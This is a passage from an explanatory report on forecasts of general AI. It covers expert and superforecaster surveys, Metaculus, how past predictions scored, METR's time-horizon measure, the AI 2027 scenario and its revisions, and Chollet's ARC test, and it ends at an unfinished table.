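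Other gaps in the sample may have made the forecast later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Since the heads of these companies give some of the earliest dates, a sample with more of their employees would presumably give an earlier date too.

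Whom a survey invites can affect its results more than who replies. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that those at a meeting on human-level AI gave significantly earlier dates than those at the two general conferences. The effect is even clearer in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, which invited readers of its newsletter and X posts to make forecasts for 2025. According to Epoch AI, half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The survey used AI Impacts' definition of HLMI and took place at roughly the same time as the one in which researchers said 2042, so the 12-year difference must come mostly from who was answering.

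Neither group is obviously the better guide. Conference authors know the technical work, but in 2016 a third of them had hardly thought about when HLMI would arrive. Readers of AI Digest think about the question a lot, many probably because they already believe HLMI will arrive soon.

### Metaculus

A survey records what people think on one day, but members of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, can revise their forecasts whenever they like. The site combines these forecasts into a community forecast.

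Metaculus's best-known question on AGI asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, average 90% on a large collection of exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. A companion question about "weakly general" AI replaces these tests with an easier Turing test, a set of Winograd schemas (sentences that test whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to), a school mathematics exam and an Atari game.

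In 2020 the community's median forecast put the first general system about 50 years away. By early 2025 the median was 2031. The community's dates differ from those of AI Impacts partly because the milestone is different. The model car task requires some physical skill, but a system could meet all four conditions without being able to do anyone's job, and there is no limit on what it could cost to run. Members are also self-selected, as AI Digest's readers were.

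The community's forecast moved to later dates between November 2025 and July 2026. Some of the question's conditions involve tests that somebody has to organise, so a system might have the required abilities for some time before the question could resolve positively.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid self-selected samples and one-off surveys. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. The institute surveys them every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting mostly political and economic events.

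Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers on AGI from April and May 2026. The institute's definition has three main parts:

- The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each of those occupations.
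- It must be commercially available, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human work.

Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, rather than forecasting the system's existence directly. They also gave the year in which they expected this agreement if it happened. The median expert put the probability of agreement at 80% and, if it happened, gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

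The 2050 date that people often quote as these experts' forecast for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the overall chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), reaching 50% in about 2057.

The institute's date is hard to reconcile with the one from AI Impacts. HLMI includes physical work and must cost less than a person, so it should be the more distant milestone. Yet researchers put it in 2042, while the panel put a system for non-physical work in 2050, despite answering 16 months later and having seen much more capable models. The institute's long and specific definition may have made people think harder about what could go wrong. Panelists may also have expected their colleagues to be slow to agree. A footnote in the institute's report describes the milestone differently,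 as the year a system outperforms the *top* human at most non-physical work, so the panelists may not all have had the same milestone in mind.

The panel's next round, which ended in June 2026, was about risks, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes.

### Whether larger models will be enough

These dates reflect a disagreement about whether researchers already know how to build AGI. If they do and only need larger models, forecasters can estimate a date from budgets and chips, as Cotra did, but nobody can say when a new idea will come if AGI requires one.

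In a survey for the AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of near-term AGI forecasts often cite this figure. It is good evidence that most respondents did not think larger models alone would be enough, but "current approaches" is vague. Companies had recently begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether that was scaling or something new.

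A person can also doubt present methods and expect AGI soon without contradiction. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, a total of 68 people. But 54 people, or 52.4%, said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have been in both groups. Some of them presumably think a breakthrough is coming soon or has just happened. The sample is far too small to show what researchers in general think.

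### Checking the forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, but the same forecasters have also made predictions about the next year or two, and the dates for many of those have passed.

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about AI and other subjects. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The experts on AI gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. One surprise proves little, but progress was faster than most people expected on all four of the tournament's questions about AI tests. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%,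 and the experts 24.6%.

AI Digest's readers did much better. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| What they forecast | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after a new model, o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
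| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: contests in computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but far too low on revenue. Epoch AI explains that their starting figure for revenue was out of date, and that the companies were taking in about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even if they had tripled the correct starting figure, their forecast would have been too low, at $19.2 billion. They also expected public worry about technology to grow much more than it did.

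*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026, including Todd's own. He had joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most of its members. He forecast that the FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. Models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

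Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even the panel's newer forecasts soon looked cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year a model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

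Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He had also misread slow starts. When a score rose from 2% to 4%, forecasters who looked at the two extra points saw almost no progress. But if a score doubles at regular intervals, that rise takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a system that still fails 96% of a test may be improving very quickly.

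The largest miss was on open problems in mathematics, which researchers had expected AI to solve in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. But the survey question was about long-standing unsolved problems in general, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. If even a few of those are important enough to count, the researchers' forecast, made less than two years earlier, was wrong by about 28 years.

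The institute's experts had come closer in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. But they disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave a probability of 81% or more, and another quarter 30% or less. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

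### Forecasts that came too early

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI except the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that developments they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

A different choice of forecasts leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of them, grading the Olympiad gold medal forecast as correct and the other four as wrong. Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025, and Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents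 would join the workforce in 2025, but his wording is vague enough that the verdict is debatable.

The ledger's selection is biased because it deliberately collects the loudest claims, which tend to be extreme. Todd's scoring has a different bias, since much of it concerns tests with numerical scores that AI companies work to improve. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, falls between the two. In a self-assessment, AI 2027 estimated that its numerical predictions had come true at about 65% of the speed it described, and later raised this to about 75%.

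Hinton, Amodei and Altman made forecasts that proved too early, and all three predicted that AI would take over a large part of somebody's work. The forecasts that proved too late were mostly about test scores, mathematics and revenue. Reading a scan can be tested, but a radiologist also talks to other doctors, decides which scan to order and takes responsibility for mistakes. A forecaster could be right about how well AI reads images and still be wrong about how many radiologists hospitals will need.

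### From test scores to a date for AGI

AI Digest's forecasters predicted test scores and also gave dates for HLMI. Epoch AI used their answers to check, in part, whether people who predict test scores well are the best guides to AGI. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

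This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what the tests mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil can accept that scores will rise quickly and still expect a late date, because he thinks an AI can score well on a test and still be far from able to do a job. RE-Bench, for example, tests the ability to do AI research with seven self-contained problems, each with a clear score and quick feedback. Actual research involves huge codebases, many tasks at once and no agreement about what counts as success.

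A test result does little to settle when AGI will come if people who expect it early and people who expect it late gave that result similar chances. Suppose Anna thinks an early and a late date equally likely. People who expect AGI early gave a certain test result a 50% chance, and people who expect it late gave it 40%. If the result comes in, Anna should multiply her even odds by 50/40, which gives 5 to 4 in favour of an early date, or a probability of 56%. If both groups had given the result the same chance, she should not change her estimate.

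The results in mathematics deserve more weight than that, because so many people on both sides considered them unlikely. They refute one argument for expecting a long wait, that AI could solve exercises with known answers but not discover anything new. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. If Moravec's paradox still holds, a machine that can prove theorems may be unable to repair a roof, and HLMI requires both.

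Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score, since customers pay only for what they think will help them. Even the enthusiasts underestimated revenue. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026.

The institute's panelists seem to have revised their forecasts modestly in response to all this. The institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

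## Longer tasks, AI 2027 and its revisions, 2024 to August 2026

Many forecasts of general AI moved earlier at the start of 2025, later in the second half of that year, and earlier again in 2026. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which follows AI closely, links the first two changes to reasoning models, a new kind of language model that OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024 and followed with o3. The models' sudden progress in mathematics and programming impressed people at first, but they later noticed how little else had improved.

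### Reasoning models and agents

Earlier language models learned mostly by predicting text that people had written. OpenAI trained o1 further by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method DeepMind had used for Atari games. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. People don't have to write solutions for the model to copy, but each problem needs an answer that a program can check, such as a number or code that passes certain tests.

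Reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer takes a lot of computation for what the model learns. An attempt may run to hundreds of pages, and the feedback doesn't show which step went wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that this kind of training might be only a millionth as efficient in its use of computation as training a model to predict the next word.

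Reasoning models also use much more computation on each question. Earlier models mostly began answering at once, whereas o1 first writes a long passage of working in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. 80,000 Hours attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement to this extra thinking time. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October 2025. Gains like this came largely without bigger training runs, so a forecaster who looked only at the size of those runs would have missed them.

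A language model only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs another program, called a scaffold. The model writes a command, such as one to run some tests, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next command. A model working in this loop is called an agent. It can fix a bug much as a programmer does, by reading the code, changing a line, running the tests and trying something else if they fail.

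To finish a long task, an agent has to recover from its mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed.

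In 2025, training models on problems with checkable answers mostly did not make them better at tasks like booking a flight or organising an event, though many people in the industry had hoped it would. 80,000 Hours thought that if agents did learn such tasks, it would be because companies had trained them on those tasks specifically. This was a good reason to expect general AI later, since teaching each kind of work separately is how people build narrow AI.

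### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary tests are a poor guide to long-term progress because models soon get nearly everything right, and their scores on the next, harder test aren't comparable with the old ones. Kwa and colleagues at METR avoided this problem by placing every task on a single scale, the time it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

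They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security.

| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
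| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and recorded over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the time. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success:

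$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $p$ is the probability that the model completes the task.
- $t$ is the time the task takes a person.
- $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is 50%.
- $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's results.

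With logarithms to base 2, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would have an 80% chance of succeeding at a 12-minute task, 50% at a one-hour task and 20% at a five-hour task, so its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but the two grew at nearly the same rate.

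A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work by itself, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

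METR's human completion times are for people new to the project. When METR gave contractors some of its own software problems, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the following figures up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

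| Model | Released or added to METR's page | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks with more long ones, which raised its estimate for GPT-5. In March it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%.

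That is small compared with the uncertainty about the longest horizons. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26 (METR, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

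On 20 November 2026, METR published a newer measurement, based on tasks related to AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

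### From 12 hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. Reaching it would take $\log_2 13.9 = 3.8$ doublings. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The doublings would take about 11 months at the faster rate, until early 2027, and about 24 months at the slower rate, until early 2028.

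| Starting point and goal | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, aiming for a month at 50% success | 3.8 | 11 months | 24 months |
| 5 hours (low end of METR's interval), same goal | 5.1 | 15 months | 33 months |
| 66 hours (high end), same goal | 1.3 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 12 hours, aiming for a month at 80% success | 6.1 | 18 months | 39 months |

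The last row assumes that the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% one.

The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. The faster rate comes from the years when companies introduced reasoning models and greatly increased their thinking time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all the computation companies could afford.

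Another assumption is that each doubling of the time horizon is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizons of GPT-4 (4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes) are near opposite ends of this easier range, so the tenfold gain between them was less impressive than it looked. Later gains were harder, which makes the recent trend stronger evidence of progress than the earlier one.

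Even a reliable one-month horizon would not by itself be AGI. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they involve no other people. Kwa and colleagues rated some of the tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as quickly on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other subjects, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a month in software might correspond to an hour or less in some other job.

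Nathan Witkin rejects the measure altogether. In *Against the METR graph*, he argues that the tasks are too artificial, and the people METR timed too few and too similar to its own staff, for the results to be very informative. His criticism is strongest for the absolute numbers. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend could still be misleading if models were improving much faster on tidy tasks than on real ones, as Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), using companies' data on their own research.

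### The scenario in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) turned trends of this kind into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, now runs the AI Futures Project. His team wrote what would happen up to mid-2025, then what would follow from that, and continued in this way until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

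The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but bungle many tasks. OpenBrain then builds enormous data centres and trains a model with $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4. Its AI systems take over more and more of its programming and research until they fully automate AI research in 2027. Recursive self-improvement then leads to AI far beyond human ability. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

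The date in such a forecast depends heavily on whether time horizons grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and even an infinite number would take only 40 months. One reason to expect this kind of growth is that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project. But a handful of models is too little data to show whether the doubling time is shrinking, or how quickly.

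Many readers took the title AI 2027 to mean that the writers thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by that year. In November 2025 the writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might, for example, give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. Her modal year is 2027, but her median, the point at which the total passes 50%, is in late 2029, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

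80,000 Hours reports that when *AI 2027* came out, its writers expected AI to surpass the best human programmers about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

### The case for longer timelines in 2025

Over 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033. 80,000 Hours attributes this partly to the cost of reasoning models. Companies had been able to raise thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to raise it to 100 minutes for ordinary use. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human engineer. But companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains, and 80,000 Hours was not confident that they would fail to do so this time.

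Another reason the *AI 2027* forecasts moved later is that they had not accounted for research getting harder as people make the easier discoveries. If progress needs twice as much research effort as before, AI that doubles the effort only keeps progress at its old speed. Including this in the model added one to two years to the forecasts.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them about 20%, but it actually slowed them down by 19%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* mentions this slowdown alongside the rising horizons. The result fits METR's finding about its own staff, because people who already know a project need much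 less help than newcomers do.

In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, AI no longer slowed programmers down but made them between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks the true figure is higher, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study in which they would sometimes have to work without it. The first trial is now poor evidence about current tools, but still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

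Ege Erdil argued in 2025 that AI able to do all the work of a remote employee was probably about two decades away. He thought each ability that models still lacked would require much more computation, and that growth in computation would have to slow, probably around 2030, when AI would already be using a large share of the world's chips and investment. He also doubted that automated researchers could make up for this, because their experiments would need computation too. Software agents and AI companies' revenue have since grown very quickly, which weighs against his view, but models' poor results on METR's tasks involving judgement fit it. His prediction of slower growth after 2030 has not yet been tested.

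Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He thought agents still could not use a computer reliably or keep learning from experience as a new employee does. Within months, agents had become much more useful for programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. That is evidence against the more pessimistic view of agents, but it reveals little about their ability to learn on the job, where 80,000 Hours saw little visible progress in 2025.

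Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, objected to METR's 50% threshold. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected the premise that one can rate a system by how long humans take to solve the problems it gets right half the time. He also scorned predictions on social media that AI would soon do a reasonable job of most messy tasks longer than an hour.

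A 50% success rate is no use for work made up of many steps that all have to succeed. With ten independent steps, the chance of finishing is about 0.1% at 50% per step and 11% at 80%. But a 50% rate can be very useful when someone can check the result quickly. If a task takes a person two hours and checking an agent's attempt takes ten minutes, trying the agent first takes an average of 70 minutes of the person's time, since they have to do the task themselves in half the cases. The 80% horizon has also doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, so the growth does not depend on the threshold. Marcus's objection therefore holds against reading a horizon as a measure of competence, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI is improving quickly.

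### The revisions of 2026

At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project was forecasting when AI would reach the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought both dates forward in April, and the team moved them again in August.

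| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the reasons for the April change came from METR. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years of work to one. At a constant four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months. It is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a sceptic could reasonably have kept the old requirement.

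The team also graded *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. Comments in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) give figures for one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual score that month was about 75%. Models had gained about 11 of the predicted 21 points, so progress was roughly half as fast as predicted.

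Another commenter on the thread thought the scenario's superexponential curve was in serious trouble, because the curve predicted an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 and GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. No model reached four hours that year. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours on METR's newer set of tasks in early 2026, months later than the curve predicted.

By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of real progress from 65% of the story's pace to 70–90%. At 65%, an event two years into the story would take just over three years and arrive in spring 2028. At 80%, it would take two and a half years and arrive in autumn 2027. The writers deserve credit for making predictions precise enough to grade, but they graded those predictions themselves. So far they have mostly been able to check test scores, spending and similar trends. The story's most dramatic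 claim is that progress will speed up enormously once AI does the research, and being roughly on schedule before then is only weak evidence for that claim.

For their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) looked for a method that relied less on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028 for the automated coder.

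The result depends strongly on the current uplift, about which the evidence disagrees.

| Current uplift | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in METR's follow-up | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

All three dates assume the same doubling time and the same goal of 20. The survey figure is probably too high, given how badly the programmers in METR's first trial judged their own speed. Lifland and colleagues agree that Anthropic's staff are probably biased, but point out that a constant bias would not explain why the staff's answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The team also built a version of the model based on AI companies' revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that its dates were similar to those from the versions based on uplift and time horizons.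 But better programming agents raise revenue, uplift and time horizons, so the three are not independent evidence.

Each forecaster then combined the methods into an overall forecast, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo gave an automated coder a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland had worked on the same scenario and used the same model. His 10% date, June 2027, was only five months after Kokotajlo's, but his 90% date, October 2070, was about 40 years after. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November Kokotajlo went further, saying that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement by AI, would come in 2027 after all.

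## Tests of generality and claims that AGI has arrived, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by how well a program performs a task, because its builders can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by programming in their own knowledge or supplying enough data. Deep Blue's skill came largely from its builders' knowledge of chess, and AlphaGo's from about a hundred million practice games. Neither program's strength at its own game shows how it would cope with an unfamiliar one.

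Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its technical details, his measure is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

- Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with.
- Experience is what it gets from practising the task.
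- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already practised.

Suppose two programs with almost no built-in knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, one in 10 games and the other in 1,000. The first scores 100 times as high as the second. A program whose author coded in the winning strategy scores close to zero, because it had nothing left to learn.

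The exact version of Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, is impossible to calculate, so he also published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

### One ARC puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The invented puzzle below is much smaller than most real ones. Letters are colours, dots are empty squares and # is grey.

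| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `B . . # . .` | `. . B # . .` |
| Example 2 | `R . . . . #` | `. . . . R #` |
| Test | `Y G . . . #` | ? |

Example 1 fits the rule that coloured squares move two places to the right, but in example 2 the red square moves four places, so a better rule is that coloured squares slide right until they hit the grey wall. In the test, G stops at the wall and Y stops behind it, which gives `. . . Y G #`. Neither example contained two coloured squares, so the solver also has to assume that solid objects don't pass through each other. ARC relies on this kind of basic knowledge about objects and simple geometry, but not on knowledge of language or culture. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this answer doesn't help.

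The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since made two harder versions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three.

| Version | What the solver must do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
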